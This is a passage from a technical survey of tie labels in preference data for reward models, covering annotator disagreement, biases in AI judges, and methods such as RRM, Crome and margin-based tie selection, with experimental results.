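Many labelling schemes combine several of these meanings in one label. A judge prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the same label for "equal quality" and "unable to decide". The lowest step of the four-point scale in *LRHP* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2024) covers both "negligibly better" and "unsure". In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), an AI judge compares responses on five criteria and returns a tie if no criterion favours either response, or if some favour A and others favour B. The prompt states that a tie can mean either equality or an unresolved trade-off.

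In Chatbot Arena, the shares of "both are bad" votes and ties changed differently over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, replacing votes for a winner, while the share of ties stayed the same.

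Chen, Zheng and Zhu attribute the change to rising standards, since the trend also appeared within individual voters and after controlling for prompt type. People were rejecting pairs of answers that they would once have ranked. Counting these votes as ties would therefore add false ties to a dataset, and their number would grow over time even if the responses stayed the same.

A split between annotators also differs from a shared judgment that two responses are equal. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) calls such a judgment "shared indifference" and treats disagreement as a legitimate difference between people. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the disagreements they examined reflected individual preferences. In their MultiPref sample, the level of detail contributed to 38% of disagreements, formatting to 20%, and errors in the responses to 14%.

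Balanced labels may suit a pair when annotators disagree about formatting and the developer wants the model to have no fixed preference. They are riskier when annotators disagree about safety. One MultiPref prompt was a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejected the idea and the other began listing methods. If a developer with a firm policy on such requests trained on this pair as a tie, the model would learn that following the policy makes no difference.

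### Separating real ties from the rest

The simplest remedy is to give judges separate labels for "equally good", "both bad" and "cannot decide". If several judges label each pair and the dataset keeps their individual labels, researchers can then tell an agreed tie from a split between judges. Jha found that many public datasets discard the individual labels.

Strength labels make split votes easier to interpret. In HelpSteer2-Preference, no annotator could choose zero, so an average that rounds to zero combines votes for both responses. Wang and colleagues also removed every pair whose three closest labels differed by more than two points. In the remaining pairs with a rounded average of zero, every label must therefore be "slightly better", with some favouring each response. Annotators who saw no real difference but had to choose would produce this pattern.

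These discarded pairs are promising candidates for training on ties, although a 2–1 vote could also occur when there is a small real difference between the responses, and the averaging may have excluded one or two stronger labels. Annotators disagreed more seriously in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, where they strongly preferred opposite responses. Averaging their labels could make such a pair look like a tie.

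AI judges are not yet a good substitute for several human labels. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge prompt from the Arena-Hard benchmark on pairs with different levels of human agreement.

| Human judgment | AI judge names a winner, MultiPref | AI judge names a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Annotators disagree | 73.8% | 57.3% |

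The judge declared ties more often when people did, but it missed about half of the agreed ties and declared many ties on other pairs. Suppose that 15% of pairs are agreed ties, annotators disagree on 39%, and the other 46% have an agreed winner. At the MultiPref rates, only 28% of the ties declared by the AI judge would be agreed ties. Requiring two such judges to both declare a tie would raise this share to 45% if their errors were independent. The increase would be smaller if they made the same mistakes.

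Reward models are no better at finding pairs that divide annotators. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a strongly divided pair as more divisive than one that annotators agreed on. Guessing gives 50%, and the ordinary reward models scored between 40 and 49%. Models that predict a range of possible scores for each response reached 62% on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2. That accuracy could help a team choose which pairs to send to more annotators, but it is too low for labelling ties automatically.

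### Position, length and style

Jha tested three recent open models as judges on MultiPref, showing them each pair in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the winner on 44.6% of pairs for one Qwen model, 24.5% for another and 23.7% for Google's Gemma 4.

Averaging over both orders of the responses removes a consistent preference for one position. If a judge's choice reverses when the responses are swapped, this shows only that its preference was too weak to overcome its position bias, not that the responses are tied. Counting reversals as ties would give one Qwen judge nearly twice as many ties as the other on the same responses.

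The output format can change which response a judge prefers. Jha asked the same judge to answer either with a single symbol or in a short structured record. The two formats gave the same label on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. Of the pairs whose winner changed, 146 moved from A to B and three moved from B to A. A judge can therefore give consistent answers in one format and still have a strong bias that a different format would reveal.

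Length has a similar effect. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people saw a tie, the AI judges that disagreed usually chose the longer response. People's preferences about length vary more. Zhang and colleagues note that annotators tend to favour long responses but often disagree about how much detail a particular answer needs. A simple correction for length could therefore remove information that some users want.

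AI judges also favour particular styles of refusal. When annotators disagreed about two refusals, in 77% of cases the judge preferred the one that encouraged the user to seek professional help, and in 12% it preferred the other. It also preferred refusals that criticized the user's request, by 65% to 25%. When one response complied and the other refused, 68% of the time it chose the one that complied. These figures measure bias on contested pairs, and the two responses in such a pair are not necessarily equal in quality. But if a developer used the judge to break ties, these biases would enter the training data as slight preferences.

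### Effort and the cost of mistakes

Deciding which of two close responses is better can take considerable work. HelpSteer2-Preference usually collected three to five labels for each pair and instructed annotators to search the internet when they were unsure about correctness. Annotators had to choose a winner, but Wang and colleagues still discarded roughly three in ten pairs because the annotators disagreed or their labels averaged zero.

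A tie option saves some of this work, but it also lets careless judges declare a tie without checking the facts. The harm depends on how far apart the answers really are. If the sunlight answers differ by only a few seconds, calling them equal would have little effect on training, but treating 8 minutes and 80 minutes as equal would teach the model to ignore a serious error.

How a tie arose therefore matters more than the label. When two responses tie on coarse scores, it is worth comparing them directly, since that can identify the better response in most cases where there is one. If a direct comparison also finds no difference, further checking is likely to take more work and reveal less. The developer can then use balanced labels, which avoid the damage done when a biased judge picks the winners, as in the two-weight example.

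Checking is more worthwhile for pairs that involve facts, safety or working code, where responses with similar wording can differ greatly in quality. A judge needs to verify that the two responses are equally good, which can take as much work as finding a winner. Training on ties saves work only when the developer already has reliable ties or can produce them by rewriting responses.

### A quick judge and a careful judge

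The reader who discussed quick impressions under the tie-training post also considered the case where no judge can measure quality perfectly. In the reader's example, a careful judgment has a correlation of 0.95 with true quality, and a quick impression 0.8. The careful judge makes fewer mistakes than the quick judge, but mostly of the same kind. A developer could use the quick judge for ordinary pairs and then train on ties that the careful judge has approved.

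This case goes beyond the main purpose of tie training, because the quick judge's labels are biased. Ties cannot make a model better than the best available judge, as was agreed in the reply to the reader, but they can still reduce the model's reliance on features that mislead only the quick judge.

Suppose, for example, that responses differ independently in accuracy, confidence of tone and length, and that only accuracy determines quality. The quick judge gives these features weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.45, and the careful judge gives them 1, 0.33 and 0. These weights reproduce the reader's correlations of 0.8 and 0.95, and the two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8 with each other.

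If both judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, a model trained only on the quick judge's labels learns that judge's weights. The table shows the effect of having the careful judge label 30% of the data, under the small-margin approximation.

| Training data | Weight on confidence, relative to accuracy | Weight on length, relative to accuracy | Correlation of the model's score with quality |
|---|---|---|---|
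| Quick judge's labels only | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 30% of pairs have the careful judge's choice of winner | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 30% are the careful judge's ties, with ordinary variation | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 30% are the careful judge's ties, with five times the variance | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| The share of ties approaches 100% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.95 |

Ties reduce the weight on length towards zero, because length misleads only the quick judge. The weight on confidence falls only to 0.33, which is the careful judge's weight. When the careful judge declares a tie between a confident answer and a plain one, the confident answer is a little less accurate. Balanced labels teach the model to accept that small loss of accuracy in exchange for confidence. Adding more ties brings the model closer to the careful judge's preferences, including that judge's mistakes.

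Ties between pairs with ordinary variation are hardly better as training data than winners picked by the careful judge. Ties have an advantage when the developer chooses pairs that differ strongly in features the careful judge ignores. The developer must also account for the effort of finding ties, since a careful judge may have to examine several pairs to find one. The judge can label winners in the other pairs so that they can still be used.

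The careful judge can also introduce a new bias. Suppose the quick judge ignores citations, but the careful judge gives them a weight of 0.33 even when they add nothing to the answer. Training on 30% of the careful judge's ties, with five times the usual variance, would raise the model's weight on citations from zero to 0.22 relative to accuracy. In the careful judge's ties, responses with more citations are less accurate, but balanced labels don't show that difference.

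When developers use AI models to check crowdworkers' labels, the models may make the same errors as the crowdworkers. All three of Jha's AI judges agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the crowdworkers missed something that the experts noticed, an AI judge would be somewhat more likely to miss it too. Having experts check a sample of ties would give a better estimate of how many are false, although it could not correct mistakes that the experts shared.

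## Constructing ties and choosing which to train on

Careful judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers build ties instead of searching for them. They can edit a feature they know is spurious, ask a language model to rewrite a response without changing its quality, or pair responses from other prompts. Some of the same projects also build pairs with a winner, and their results are the closest evidence on how the two kinds of data compare.

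### Editing a known feature

The safest edits are those a program can make. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues made ties by matching the winner of an ordinary pair with a copy that differed only in its spurious features. In their hotel task, they replaced the copy's seven irrelevant details with those of another hotel. Their other task used real pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer. They scattered blue-diamond emojis through the answers so that the safe one usually had more, then deleted every emoji from a copy of the safe answer.

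These ties are exact, but they correct only the features that the developer edits. For example, a tie between two responses that differ only in their emojis cannot lower a model's weight on flattery. Like aimed pairs, these ties miss features that nobody has named, but they keep a tie's natural stopping point.

### Rewriting a response

A language model can change features that a simple program cannot, such as tone, but it may also change the text's quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a model asked to alter one attribute often alters others, for instance by making the text more formal or removing HTML tags.

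Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced this problem by rewriting each response twice. GPT-4o first added the feature, such as jargon, and then removed it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that most side effects of rewriting would appear in both.

Each of the three people judging a pair could also answer "tie". For each feature, the majority chose "tie" or the votes split three ways in only 2 to 15 of the 100 pairs. Some of the other pairs may still have been equal, because three people who choose at random between two equal responses always produce a majority.

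The overall pattern of votes is more informative. People preferred the flattering version about half the time. Among the flattery pairs with a majority winner, the reported agreement rate implies that about 22% of votes were unanimous, compared with 25% if each person had flipped a coin. As a group, these pairs look much like ties. People preferred the version with jargon only 21% of the time, and the longer version 34% of the time, so those pairs don't look like ties. Balanced labels on them would teach a model to be indifferent to features that people mildly dislike.

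Testing a type of rewrite therefore takes less work than testing each pair individually. With 100 pairs, the share of wins for the rewritten version has a standard error of about five percentage points. That is precise enough for a developer to reject an instruction such as "make it longer" if it usually makes answers worse, though it doesn't show which rewrites failed.

### Rewrites with a winner

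For training, Bharadwaj and colleagues used rewrites to build preferences instead of ties. They chose ordinary pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature, rewrote the losing response to add it, and kept the original winner. Each new pair therefore trains the model against a known feature. They fine-tuned four reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, sometimes with a few hundred additional examples.

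After this training, the share of test pairs on which the models disagreed with the majority of people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Disagreement fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists. The researchers attribute the increases to overcorrection, since the models had already favoured flattery less than people did and lists about as much. Overcorrection is a known risk of aimed pairs, but both increases are well within the margin of error.

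Ties would not necessarily have matched people's preferences better than the aimed pairs did. People chose the longer version 34% of the time. A model trained on pairs aimed jointly against length, jargon and vagueness chose it 45% of the time, down from 60%. Perfect indifference would have left the model further from people's preferences, at 50%.

### Pairing responses across prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM* ("robust reward model"), made ties by pairing answers that are both irrelevant to the question, without rewriting anything or naming a spurious feature. For example, two answers about baking bread are equally useless to someone who asks how long sunlight takes to reach the Earth.

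For each prompt, they drew two other prompts at random, which gave six responses in all, two per prompt. A response written for the prompt beats any response written for another prompt, and two responses written for other prompts tie. Each original pair yields 14 new pairs, eight with a winner and six tied.

Most of these pairs are too easy to teach a model much. The researchers therefore trained a reward model on the original data and ran it on half of the new pairs. They kept a pair only if the model's predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the correct value, which is 0.5 for a tie. A tie was therefore kept only if the model's scores for the two responses differed by at least 0.85. About a third of the tested pairs passed, and the training set grew from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

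The new reward model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, against 80.6% for the original. It gained 14 points on difficult chat questions and lost 4 on reasoning. The researchers then used each reward model to label data for DPO. They also trained a version without the ties, which allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of pair.

| Data for the reward model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Average response length |
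|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 7.27 | 33.5% | 2,416 characters |
| Original pairs and new pairs with a winner | 8.44 | 51.7% | 1,722 characters |
| Original pairs, new pairs with a winner and ties | 8.31 | 52.5% | 1,723 characters |

The pairs with a winner account for almost all of the improvement. Adding ties raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.8 points and slightly lowered the overall MT-Bench score. Liu, Xiong and colleagues conclude that dropping the ties slightly hurts quality, but differences this small could easily be noise.

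The way the winners were balanced may explain why the ties had so little further effect. Before filtering, the new winners (the on-topic responses) include every original winner and loser equally often, and so do the new losers (the off-topic ones). The new winners are therefore not longer than the new losers on average, even though about 60% of the original winners were the longer response. Filtering then favours pairs that the biased model gets wrong, such as a short relevant answer against a long irrelevant one. In the final data, winners were slightly shorter than losers on average. The new pairs thus work like aimed pairs, but nobody has to choose the target.

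These results do not show that slight preferences are better than ties, because the gap between a relevant answer and an irrelevant one is large, and the reward model trained on both kinds of pair also had more training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by a different research team, also found RRM's approach effective, but that finding is not specific to the ties.

The theory of tie training does not cover ties of this kind. Moya and colleagues point out that responses to different prompts generally differ in causal features as well as spurious ones. If one bread recipe is correct and the other is dangerous, labelling them a tie as answers to the sunlight question could train a model to give accuracy less weight. A model that judges accuracy only in relation to the prompt would avoid this. But a flexible model could also learn to rate two responses equally only when both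 are off-topic, and still favour long answers everywhere else.

### One pair of texts, two labels

Srivastava and colleagues combined rewriting with cross-prompt ties in a method called Crome. For each prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, listed five attributes that determine the quality of a response, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrote responses to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. The label follows from how each pair was made, so nobody has to judge a close pair. If the change is small, this method produces slight preferences with fairly reliable labels.

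The drawback is that spurious features tend to change too. An answer rewritten to be clearer or more complete will often be longer. Crome's main remedy is to take a pair of responses, attach an unrelated prompt and label the pair a tie, using the half-and-half loss. (The paper prints this term with the wrong sign, which would push the two scores apart, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)

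A small calculation shows why training on slight preferences and ties together works. Suppose the better response is always more accurate by 0.2 and longer by 1, and the model starts with no weight on either feature. Under the small-margin approximation, training on these slight preferences alone gives length a weight of 1.92 and accuracy 0.38, because length accounts for most of the difference between the two responses. Suppose the same responses are also included as ties under unrelated prompts, where neither is an accurate answer but one is still longer. Length must then have a weight of 0, because the tied responses differ only in length. Accuracy needs a weight of 10 to account for the slight preferences by itself.

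The table compares reward models built on Gemma-2-9B, all trained using UltraFeedback. The reWordBench test applies changes that should not affect quality, such as added quotation marks, paraphrases and typos.

| Training data | Unseen UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

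Accuracy on familiar data barely changed, which is consistent with Crome mainly reducing reliance on spurious features. Crome also scored 8.5 points higher on reasoning than ordinary training, so cross-prompt ties do not seem to harm reasoning in general.

Srivastava and colleagues tried several kinds of tie, and every version that included ties beat the version trained only on rewrites with a winner. Cross-prompt ties did best on RewardBench. Ties made by rewriting the loser to match the winner's content while keeping the loser's style did best on reWordBench, though the researchers caution that these rewrites match the content imperfectly. They also tested simple paraphrases, but note that a paraphrase can accidentally change the quality and may not vary style in the ways that real responses do.

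This result differs from RRM's, where ties added almost nothing. A plausible reason is that RRM's new winners were already balanced, while Crome's rewrites tend to add spurious features along with quality, which leaves more for the ties to correct. Neither experiment tested the ties without the new winner pairs, so the results show only what ties add to such pairs.

Crome's performance also depends on the model that does the rewriting. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B in place of Gemini, its lead over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 points to 3.2.

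### Ties that do nothing and ties that do harm

Automatic methods can produce far more ties than a developer wants to train on. One method, by Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), uses neutral or tie-like pairs to reduce length bias. Moya and colleagues note that both this method and RRM keep many pairs even after filtering, and they ask whether a small, well-chosen set would work nearly as well.

The method starts with a model trained only on ordinary pairs. Training on a tie changes nothing if this model already treats the two options as equal, so the best ties are those that reveal a bias in the model.

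To compare ties, they define the model's spurious reliance, E, as the average squared contribution of spurious features to its score differences on ordinary pairs. Squaring counts a bias for long answers and a bias against them equally. They then calculate how much E would fall if a small amount of one tie were added to the training data:

influence = ( β / 2N ) × tanh( m / 2 ) × ( ∇E · K⁻¹d )

N is the number of ordinary pairs, m is the model's margin on the tie, and d is the list of spurious differences between the two responses. The gradient ∇E gives the rate at which E changes with each spurious weight. The matrix K describes how strongly the ordinary pairs constrain the spurious weights once the causal weights have readjusted. The influence of a tie is how strongly it pushes on the weights, multiplied by how well the resulting change targets the model's current bias.

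A positive influence means that the tie lowers E, but the influence can also be negative. Suppose length correlates at 0.9 with accuracy, flattery is unrelated to both, and the model has a weight of 0.2 on length and 0.5 on flattery. In one tie, one answer is more flattering than the other and shorter by the same amount. The model prefers that answer by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so training on the tie lowers the weight on flattery and raises the weight on length by equal amounts.

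The ordinary pairs constrain the weight on length only about a fifth as strongly as the weight on flattery, because the weight on accuracy can compensate for changes in the weight on length. The weight on length therefore rises about five times as fast as the weight on flattery falls, and overall reliance on spurious features grows. Under the small-margin approximation, this can happen only when spurious features are correlated with causal ones. Without that correlation, no exact tie has a negative influence.

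The influences of several ties approximately add up, so the best set of a given size is the ties with the highest influence. This approximation can fail when ties substantially affect training. In an earlier example, ties in which the longer answer was always more flattering raised the overall spurious weight from 0.10 to 0.13. The formula gives those ties a positive influence, which is correct for the first few, but they increase reliance once they make up more than about half a per cent of the data.

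### Keeping the ties with the largest margins

Computing influence requires the matrix K and a measure of spurious reliance, both of which are hard to obtain for a language model. Moya and colleagues therefore propose ranking ties by the absolute size of the model's margin and keeping those with the largest margins. This requires only the probabilities that the trained model and the reference policy give to each response.

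They justify the rule by assuming that spurious differences follow a normal distribution and vary in the ties in the same pattern as in ordinary pairs. The expected influence of a tie with margin m is then:

expected influence = ( λ / N ) × m × tanh( m / 2 )

The positive constant λ is the same for every tie. In this formula, a large margin both makes the push stronger and suggests that the tie is well aimed. A tie with a margin of 2 has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.2. RRM's filter, published two years earlier, uses the same idea but sets a minimum margin instead of a number of ties.

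In linear models, where the researchers could calculate influence exactly, the formula correctly predicted whether a tie would raise or lower reliance in 99.8% of cases. Every tie it predicted would do harm did so. On the reversed test, 100 ties chosen by the margin rule gave the same accuracy as about 300 chosen at random. In a neural network, 500 ties chosen by margin beat 1,500 chosen at random.

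The language-model tests used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on 5,000 ordinary pairs and on ties chosen from a pool of 2,000. A coin flip set the label of each tie, and every method used the same labels. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Ties added | Hotels, reversed test | Hotels, uninformative details | Emojis, reversed test | Emojis, uninformative emojis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
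| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

The rule helped most on the hotel task, where a quarter of the ties gave nearly the full benefit. Accuracy also rose when the spurious details carried no information, so the model had not simply learned to penalize attractive hotels. The average squared margin on unseen hotel ties fell from 27.4 with no ties in training to 5.1 with 500 random ties and 1.4 with 500 selected ones.

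The model's reliance on emojis was harder to correct. Even with all 2,000 ties, the model scored 92.6% when emojis followed the training pattern and 75.5% when the pattern was reversed. The words were the same in both tests, so the emojis still affected many of its choices.

The influence calculation takes more computation than the margin rule, but it performed only about as well on hotels and worse on emojis. The researchers repeated both tasks with Qwen3-4B, a larger model. With 500 ties, the margin rule scored 62.6% on the reversed hotel test, against 27.2% for random selection. On emojis, it scored 71.1%, against 63.4% for random selection. Each Qwen result comes from a single run, and the margin rule's hotel score fell by almost 10 points between 300 and 400 ties, so the exact figures are unreliable.

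It would be useful to compare selecting ties by the model's margins with selecting those that differ most in the spurious feature, but this comparison is missing. The developer knows the spurious feature in these tasks, and could simply keep ties such as those with eight emojis on one side and none on the other. The comparison would show whether the margins add anything to what the developer already knows.

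### Retraining or continuing

After choosing the ties, Moya and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on the ordinary pairs and the ties. They also tried continuing to train the model that had supplied the margins. On the hotel task with 100 ties, continuing scored 67.3% on the reversed test, against 55.9% for retraining. With all 2,000 ties, continuing scored 80.2%, against 95.3% for retraining.

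Continuing training did not reduce the model's sensitivity to spurious details either. Its average squared margin on unseen hotel ties was 32.8 with all 2,000 ties, up from 27.4 before any were added. Accuracy may have improved because the second pass through the ordinary pairs enlarged all the margins, including those based on price and distance. A developer who tests only accuracy could therefore wrongly conclude that the bias had shrunk.

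Using 500 selected ties instead of 2,000 shortens the final training run from 7,000 examples to 5,500, but the developer must first train a model on the 5,000 ordinary pairs to get the margins. Selection therefore saves training time only if that model already exists, as it does when a developer has noticed a bias in a finished model and wants to correct it.

### False ties and the number of ties

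The margin rule is riskier when the pool contains false ties. A large margin on a supposed tie may reflect the model's bias, but it may also reflect a real difference in quality. Suppose 10% of the pairs in a pool are false ties, and their margins vary twice as widely as those of real ties because quality contributes to them. If both groups' margins are normally distributed, false ties make up more than a fifth of the quarter of the pool with the largest margins, and more than half of the top 5%.

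The hotel and emoji experiments could not reveal this problem, because a program made every tie exact. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties and how to build a useful pool when nobody knows which feature is spurious.

The rule could instead help a team decide which ties to check, by ranking the pool by margin and having people or automatic tests examine only the top candidates. Pairs that pass are likely to be valuable for training, and those that fail can still serve as ordinary preferences. For code or mathematics, running the program or comparing the final answers can partly settle whether a pair is tied without relying on anyone's taste. Checks of tone or level of detail depend on how good the judge is.

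No method yet exists for choosing how many ties to use. On both language-model tasks, accuracy on the reversed test was highest with the full pool of ties, which made up 29% of the training data. The full pool did not lower accuracy on the usual hotel test, but it lowered accuracy on the usual emoji test from 96.1% to 92.6%, because emojis had been a helpful clue there. A developer who knows the spurious feature can add ties until accuracy stops improving on a test in which that feature carries no information. Developers cannot build such a test for a feature that nobody has identified.
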